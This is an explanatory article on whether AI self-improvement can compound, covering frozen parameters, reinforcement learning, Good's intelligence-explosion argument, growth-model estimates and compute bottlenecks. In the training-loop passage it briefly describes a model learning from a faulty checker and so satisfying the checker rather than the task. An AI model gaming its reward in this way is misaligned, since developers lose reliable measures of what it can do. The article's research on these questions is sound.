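# Whether AI self-improvement can compound, and why deployed models have frozen parameters

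## What self-improvement and frozen parameters mean

AI self-improvement is any process in which an AI system helps produce a better version of itself or its output. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already revise their drafts, learn during training from their own scored attempts, and write a growing share of the code for their successors. Self-improvement compounds if each gain makes the next one larger or quicker, and AI could then advance far faster than it does today. But progress levels off if gains get harder to find as they accumulate.

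Most models that people use do not learn from being used. A developer trains a model, fixes the numbers inside it, tests it and releases it. Those numbers then stay the same however many people talk to it. A model that cannot change may still take part in runaway improvement because of how models are developed.

### From training to a user's question

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. What it computes depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers. These numbers start out random, so an untrained model's predictions are noise.

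Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". The model reads the first five words and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02. The training program turns this into an error score, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token: −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would have been about 0.7. The program then works out, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and a gradient update moves each parameter a small step against its slope:

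new value = old value − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter at 0.800 with a slope of 2 moves to 0.798, so one update changes very little. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the program averages the loss over many passages before each step and repeats the step until it has worked through trillions of tokens. The fact about Paris ends up stored across many parameters together, and these are also used for French grammar and long division. This is why training only on new data can damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

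Pretraining yields a model that continues text plausibly. To get one that solves problems, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, receives scores and becomes likelier to repeat what scored well. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains that when an attempt reaches the right answer, the next stage of training makes more text of that kind likely. In one common scheme, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a factor equal to its score minus the average score. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a factor of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The gradient update then raises or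 lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its factor. If all eight fail, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The parameters change by the same kind of step as in pretraining, but the model wrote the material it learns from, which is why this stage counts as self-improvement.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at one moment. If a run goes wrong, engineers return to an earlier checkpoint. When training ends, they choose a checkpoint, test its abilities and safety, and release it. For most commercial models, this means loading identical copies onto many servers.

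When a user asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, the server runs the question through the function, picks a next token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, uses the parameters without changing them. If the user replies that the answer was wrong, the model may well do better because the correction is now part of its input, but a new conversation won't include that correction. Some products save notes about a user and insert them into the next conversation, which looks like learning but doesn't change the parameters. The company may also keep the conversation and train on it months later, producing a new checkpoint that needs its own tests.

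A frozen model's parameters are fixed, but its performance can still vary greatly with different instructions, better tools or more time to work. Developers freeze models partly because further training can make them forget things they learned earlier, and partly because a safety test of one checkpoint is weak evidence of how the model would behave after another month of updates.

### Three loops and what each leaves behind

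In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers posted between 2024 and 2026 and argued that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" lump together separate ambitions. They suggest asking what the system improves. A closely related question is what remains once the improvement is over, and the answer separates three loops.

The shortest loop runs inside a single answer. A model drafts a reply, criticises the draft and rewrites it, perhaps several times. This may improve the reply, but Chen and colleagues write that "refined outputs evaporate when the episode ends", so the next user gets the same model.

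A training run contains a longer feedback loop. Each round of reinforcement learning makes the model slightly better at the task, so it produces better attempts for the next update to learn from. The gain persists because it is stored in the parameters. How far the model can improve depends on the quality of the scores, since a model that learns from a faulty checker gets better at satisfying that checker and may not get better at the task.

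The third loop runs from one generation of models to the next. A finished model writes training code, generates training data or tests a new method, and engineers use the results to build its successor. The code, data and method persist outside the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives each new model a task of this type, according to its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Later training runs could use a speed-up found this way long after the model that found it is retired.

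Freezing a model at release stops the second loop for that model but leaves the third open. Suppose a frozen model A writes a program that makes training a fifth cheaper. Engineers use the program to train model B, which they also freeze, and B finds a saving that A missed. Neither model learned anything after release, and B need not have inherited any parameters from A, but the sequence still improved. Freezing does mean that gains in the models' own skill contribute to further improvements only when a new checkpoint goes into service, which can happen inside a laboratory before the public release. Each new checkpoint also gives people an opportunity to test what they have built.

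Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. In the third loop, it is the combination of a company's staff, models, code and computers, rather than the model alone. This combination is the improver, meaning that it produces the next improvement, and whether gains compound depends on whether it gets better at doing so.

Some methods don't fit neatly into one loop. An AI agent, a model that works through a task with tools, can store notes and skills outside its parameters, in files that persist from one task to the next. Test-time training does change parameters during use, but often only for the current question or session. Chen and colleagues count 393 papers on improvement during deployment and 340 on improvement through training, but only 139 on automated research, the closest published work to the third loop. That last count probably understates the real activity, because outsiders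 see only what laboratories choose to publish.

### Good's argument

The idea that such a sequence could run away predates this machinery. Its classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

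Good got the date wrong, but he did expect the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He left later machines to their ultraintelligent designers and declined to guess what principles they would use. His argument is therefore about the third loop, in which a designer produces a successor, and it doesn't require a machine to change while it runs. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later described something different. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which collects sixty years of such definitions, lists his term "seed AI" for a system designed to understand and modify itself. Frozen parameters rule out the simplest form of seed AI, in which the running system rewrites its own network, but they don't affect Good's argument.

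The weak point in Good's reasoning is the word "unquestionably", because an explosion does not follow from each machine designing a better one. If the first successor is 10 per cent better than its designer, the next is 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before, every machine improves on its maker, but the line never gets more than about 21 per cent beyond the first machine. An explosion requires a further premise about the size and speed of successive gains. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed one, which Cunningham also records, called the "proportionality thesis". It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether anything like this is true is an empirical question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names two ways it could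 fail. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or progress may be delayed by the need for something that intelligence alone does not supply quickly, such as computing power for experiments.

### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) and may have coined it, but it has since come to mean several incompatible things. Two of the economists behind that study sorted these meanings in a research note for METR, an organisation that measures what advanced AI models can do. They write that everyone agrees RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but people disagree about how much feedback is needed to count as RSI.

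On the loosest definition, any feedback counts as RSI. The note attributes this view to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, among others. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors". These definitions are too broad. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a technology need only contribute to its own improvement, almost any technology in history qualifies. For example, engineers have long used computers to design better computers.

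A stricter usage requires feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every twelve months grows exponentially. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, then six, then three), growth is faster than exponential, and on paper infinitely many doublings fit into two years. METR's note lists Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, under this usage. His own article, *Lossy self-improvement*, words it a little differently and sets three conditions: the loop is closed, each generation yields bigger improvements than the one before, and no friction builds up that would flatten the curve. Lambert accepts that models already improve themselves but denies that this is RSI, because he expects friction to break all three conditions.

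The third usage defines RSI by who does the work. Favaro and Clark use the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Even this usage is not consistent. Cunningham quotes Clark, in a newsletter of the same month, distinguishing this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one in which the laboratories' productivity gains compound.

Whether RSI is already happening depends on the definition. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still chose what to build and directed the work. RSI has been under way for some time if any feedback counts, but not if the term means full autonomy. Favaro and Clark write of full autonomy, "We are not there yet." They place the remaining gap in judgement, above all in choosing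 which goals to pursue.

Under the growth definition, the figure can't settle the question because it doesn't measure the rate of progress. If writing code was never what held research back, the share of code could rise from 3 to 80 per cent while models improved no faster than before. Settling the question requires an estimate of how strongly better models speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation that this effect is still too weak for growth to accelerate on its own.

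The confusion extends beyond theorists. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called this recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic's own essay reserved the term for something that had not yet happened. A reader who assumed that both used the same definition would wrongly think Anthropic had backed away from its earlier claim.

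In response, Cunningham and colleagues drop the phrase as a technical term and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. This question is separate from whether people are still involved in the research. Progress could slow down in a fully automated laboratory if each new idea took more effort to find than the last, and it could accelerate in a laboratory where a fixed number of people chose every experiment, if their models made them productive enough.

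## How to calculate whether improvements compound

In the earlier example of machines whose gains start at 10 per cent and halve each time, each gain causes another gain f times its own size, with f = 0.5. The whole chain adds up to

10 × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = 10 / (1 − f)

which is 20 percentage points (the earlier 21 per cent came from multiplying the gains instead of adding them). Feedback has doubled the first gain. With f = 0.9 it would multiply the first gain by ten, and with f = 0.95 by twenty, so near 1 a small error in measuring f changes the forecast a great deal. From f = 1 upwards the sum has no limit, because every link adds at least as much as the one before.

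*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops this idea into a "reproduction number" for AI research, which compares how strong the feedback is with how quickly further progress gets harder. As with infections in an epidemic, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. The number depends on how the research process works and need not reach 1 at any particular level of model ability. A laboratory could therefore pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1.

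The chain doesn't include how long each improvement takes, though. The same 20 points could arrive in a month or over a decade, and even with f above 1, each link might take longer than the last. Including time requires a growth model.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995, and most formal work on AI self-improvement adapts it. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when a given level of performance takes half as much computing power. Then

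growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how productive extra effort is. It is normally at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same effort can buy, so a team of constant size that needed 12 months for its first doubling needs 24 for the next and 48 for the one after.

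Now let AI do the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop with two parts: better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and this workforce builds still better systems. If the stock of chips stays fixed and software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

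growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

with the number of chips folded into k. Everything depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each doubling makes the next one quicker. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, it slows down. With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the later ones run as follows:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
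|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 6 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 30 years |

Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but overstates the speedup in the top row, since r = 1.2 then requires λ = 1.2. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is still 1.2, but successive doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months. So r determines whether growth accelerates, and β affects how quickly it accelerates.

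In a closed loop, r has the same role as f. A lasting 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually raises efficiency by r per cent, which supplies r per cent more effort, and so on.

In the top row of the table, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the two years after the tenth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. A curve that shoots to infinity tells us that something outside the equation must take over before then. Ord also shows that the infinity comes partly from the choice of equation. If A increases at a rate proportional to A·log A, it outruns every exponential but remains finite at every date. (Readers who go on to Ord's paper should note that r there stands for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, although it passes 1 at the same point.)

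In Ord's account, the physical limit on the curve is the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. If it cannot shrink towards zero, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each round. For frozen models, a round that changes the parameters takes as long as bringing a new checkpoint into service. If that takes three months, the loop runs four times a year. Better software for running an existing model can help sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, lists retraining time as one of two major obstacles to an explosion. They expect it to slow progress but see plausible ways around it.

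### Exponential trends without a closed loop

AI has improved at a roughly exponential rate for years, but the trend alone doesn't show that improvements are compounding, because the growth model produces the same trend with no feedback from AI. Suppose r is 0.7 and a company doubles its research effort every year by hiring people and buying chips. Efficiency settles into 0.7 doublings a year, or one every 17 months, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If the company stops expanding, growth slows.

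Inputs have grown about this fast or faster. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A steady trend is therefore compatible with an r well below 1. An upward bend would not be conclusive either, because faster spending could cause it.

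When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers use this ratio to estimate r without observing a closed loop.

### Estimates of r

Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that efficiency grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.92 a year and laboratory staff at 0.86, or about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these rates is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

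The paper compares this figure with earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used the history of computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, looked at language models and computer vision. Davidson produced one estimate with Eth and another with Thomas Houlden.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
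|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson, for Forethought | several fields of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

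Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, using a fixed amount of computing power. The table supports this as a possibility but doesn't justify much confidence in it.

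The biggest problem is measuring efficiency growth, the top of the fraction. Tadepalli pools four measurements that differ by more than a factor of ten. The highest, 1.17 a year, comes from the falling price of getting a fixed score on a graduate-level science test with openly available models. The lowest, 0.09, comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular inventions. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Inventions whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for the rest. If only that remainder were available at fixed computing power, r would be about 0.1, and a closed loop would slow almost at once.

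Cunningham and colleagues take this finding seriously but doubt that it is conclusive. Laboratories have had fast-growing computing power, which gave them good reason to look for methods that suit large training runs. Researchers limited to a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods and find them, but nobody has tested this at a leading laboratory.

Measuring the inputs is also hard. Tadepalli counts staff, but company headcounts mix researchers with everyone else. If research effort actually grew as fast as the stock of chips, the same efficiency figure would give an r of about 0.77. Tadepalli acknowledges that the data cover different periods. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025.

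Even a perfect estimate of r from historical data would describe laboratories with thousands of people, whereas a closed loop might have the equivalent of millions. An essay from Epoch AI questions the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion regardless of how many there already are. Researchers have to divide their work into useful tasks, do them simultaneously, and combine the results. If this gets harder as the workforce grows, λ falls, and so does r. The essay still describes a technological explosion as probable after automation, but on weaker empirical grounds.

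Another difficulty is what A measures. Doubling efficiency gives a laboratory twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli objects that the standard model overstates what more researchers can achieve. It implies that enough first-year computer-science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which is hard to believe.

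Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks. AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can do, and the share that only humans can do must shrink fast enough, or those tasks will hold up the rest. Tadepalli estimates how fast that share shrinks from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate assumes that task length alone determines what AI can do, in which case each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. The resulting figure, which must also exceed 1, is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. In 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent.

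Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability. It depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The need for experiments could stop an explosion even if r were well above 1.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

An AI researcher with a new idea for training usually has to try it, and trying it takes chips. If better software multiplies the thinking in a laboratory a hundredfold while the chips stay the same, the effect on research depends on how well thinking can stand in for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important. Research output, relative to today, would then rise like this:

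| Thinking, with experiments fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is below 1, output in this example levels off at twice today's level, and almost all of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase. If σ is above 1, output keeps rising because careful design and small tests can substitute for large tests.

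Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which growth accelerates for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by thinking's share of the effort must exceed 1. With a share of one half, r must exceed 2, which few published estimates do except at the top of their ranges. If σ is below 1, research effort can't pass its ceiling, and growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

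They then tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in this period. If companies responded by using much more of it per employee, that suggests computing power and labor are good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, far above 1.

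But models also grew. A laboratory that buys ten times the computing power and trains models ten times as large can run no more frontier experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, for the same companies and years, they got the opposite answer, with σ estimated at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

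Neither version is clearly right. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if that version described research correctly. Both versions rely on limited data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

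Much of the dispute therefore rests on intuition. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI argument that no good estimate of σ exists, and that inputs elsewhere in the economy often limit one another. Eth and Davidson think a shortage of experiments would slow an explosion without necessarily preventing it. Both could be partly right, since Whitfill has suggested that σ may fall as the ratio of thinking to experiments moves far outside the range of the data. In that case, an acceleration could run for a while and then fizzle out.

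The calculation assumes a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models how progress in software helps other fields of research and how higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research plus 5 per cent automation elsewhere produces infinite growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. Explosive growth is therefore possible even if r is below 1 in software alone, although factories and revenue respond more slowly than code. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it can't be used to estimate how close that is.

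### A calculation with current figures

AI does not yet do all the research, so today's loop is weaker than r alone would suggest. Cunningham and colleagues extend the growth model to cover this case. More efficient software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces more efficient software. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of three responses to be above 1:

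return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first term is r, which they set at about 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In Epoch AI's data, 1 per cent more training compute goes with a gain of about 0.065 index points, and they assume that 1 per cent more software efficiency gives the same gain. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, so a gain of one point must raise it by at least about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so under the model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

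To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 is 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff put the speed-up from a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, below the threshold. Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.56. If f in the chain were 0.56, feedback would a little more than double the long-run effect of, say, hiring more researchers, but would not sustain an acceleration.

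The conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate by Ho that efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements at every stage of development are counted. Replacing the tripling with this estimate would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, which 9 per cent would exceed. But they think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high. It comes from the staff's own reports, and speeding up people's work speeds up research as a whole by less because research also needs chips. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would leave the product at about 0.6 with Ho's estimate and 0.3 without it.

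An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If the first eight points added 2 per cent each, the last eight must have added about 15 per cent each to reach a fourfold gain, and the loop would be at the threshold now. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had risen a hundredfold in six months. The loop probably still falls short of the threshold today, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

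### Why an acceleration might fizzle out

The loop could pass the threshold and later fall below it, because the three responses can change as it runs. Lambert's argument about friction implies that they will fall. Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways this could happen.

Research could run short of human judgement about what to try, or of chips to run experiments, run the AI researchers or train the next model. It could also run short of data. One view is that most of the progress credited to algorithms actually comes from better training data, some of it produced by filtering that a developer can do only once. Another is that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from existing data, so data need not become scarce.

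A second danger is that AI improves only some parts of the software. Suppose training involves two processes of equal cost, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45 per cent, and even eliminating that process's cost would cut the original total by only 50 per cent. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think such limited "growth spurts" are likely, because AI helps most where results are easy to check.

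The gains might also stay narrow. Models could become very good at optimising training code without becoming much better at the work the wider economy needs, or at research that leads to major breakthroughs. Software efficiency would improve faster, but most users would see little change. A narrow system might still happen to find a method that broadens its own abilities, such as a more efficient way to learn during use.

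Money and politics could also limit compounding. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and investment in computing can't grow faster than the economy for ever. Two of the paper's authors at METR write in a note on it that they don't find the evidence for any of the technical bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

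There is some direct evidence that AI agents run out of research ideas early. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their cost with that of human contributors, who need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people, so adding more robots of the same height doesn't help. However, the agents' cost curve comes from one run on one small problem, and a more capable model may find improvements that these agents couldn't.

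## How to judge gains from reinforcement learning

During a training run, a model learns from its own attempts, and a developer can measure its performance after every few updates. A rising score can mean that the model now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally, or that it can solve problems it couldn't solve before. The difference matters for compounding because reliability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while each newly solvable problem gives the model more to learn from.

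### One update, step by step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. Each update starts with 48 mathematics problems, and the model writes 16 answers to each. A verifier compares each final answer with the known solution. Each answer then gets the factor described earlier, which is its score minus the group's average.

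Suppose one answer in 16 is right. The average score is 0.0625, so the right answer gets a factor of +0.94 and each wrong one gets −0.06. Many recipes also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.24, which changes the factors to +3.9 and −0.26. A rare success therefore gets a large push, whereas if 15 of the 16 answers had been right, each would have got only +0.26.

The same factor applies to every token in an answer, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. The training program averages over the batch and takes one gradient step. In large runs, some chips generate answers while others adjust the parameters, and the chips generating answers may be using parameters that are several updates old. The program corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, with a cap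 to limit how much an outdated answer can change the model.

With this procedure, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a success only 1.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999^16). At a success rate of 5 per cent, 56 per cent of groups contain a success. Khatri and colleagues got better results by leaving both kinds of group out of the batch, and by permanently dropping any problem once the model solved it at least 90 per cent of the time.

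RL thus works on problems of intermediate difficulty. Its gains can compound if practice on these problems also raises the success rate on harder ones enough to bring them into that range. Otherwise, the model runs out of such problems and stops improving.

### What AlphaZero had that language models lack

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so its games were neither too easy nor too hard at any level of skill. The rules also gave it a perfect verifier, because they determine the result of a game regardless of how the players reached it. By contrast, a fixed list of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as a model improves, and no rule determines whether an essay or a research plan is good.

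Even with these advantages, AlphaZero's progress flattened. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after about 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, and its rating rose little after that. This may be partly because perfect play limits how high a chess rating can go. AlphaZero's skills were also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained on chess could not play Go or design a better learning program.

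### Testing for new ability

The usual test gives a model many tries at each problem and asks whether any of them succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.05 of solving a problem on each try, a single try usually fails, but at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. If reinforcement learning raises p to 0.6, the model's success rate on one try rises twelvefold, although it may not solve any problem that it couldn't already solve given enough tries.

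RL can raise a model's average score on one try but lower its score on 100 tries when p, the chance of solving a problem on one try, rises for some problems and falls for others. Suppose a base model (the model before RL) has p = 0.05 on each of two problems, and RL raises one to 0.6 but lowers the other to zero. The average score on one try rises from 5 to 30 per cent, while the expected share of problems solved at least once in 100 tries falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

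Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested openly available base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and their RL-trained versions on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL versions solved more problems when given one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RL version at 128 tries. In the researchers' own training run, the score on one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the score on 256 tries fell.

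A model with hundreds of tries might guess the correct numerical answer. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in one benchmark. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The results were the same in coding as in mathematics, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

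One paper concludes that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways to reason. The evidence that RL makes the model better at finding those solutions is strong. The claim that it adds no new ways to reason rests partly on a check that the base model would plausibly have written the RL model's answers, and that check covered only two problems.

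### The reply from longer training

Perhaps these runs were too short or too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 project led by Mingjie Liu at the chip company NVIDIA, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 updates on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The training took 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). To preserve variety, the team penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. They reported that the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

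In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested the released models on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 tries at each. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Four of the testers, including Liu, had worked on ProRL, so this unfavourable result came partly from its own developers.

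Some of these changes must be due to luck. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 tries on average, it has a 37 per cent chance of failing 8,192 times in a row. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain a ratio of nearly four to one.

### What the 2026 tests add

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the losses from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) hide real gains. If a model gets one answer in eight right, at least one of 256 tries is already almost certain to succeed. More practice on that problem can hardly improve this chance, called pass@256, but can still push the model away from approaches needed for other problems. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between passes 5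 and 20, its average score on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent with one try per problem, and fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent with 256 tries.

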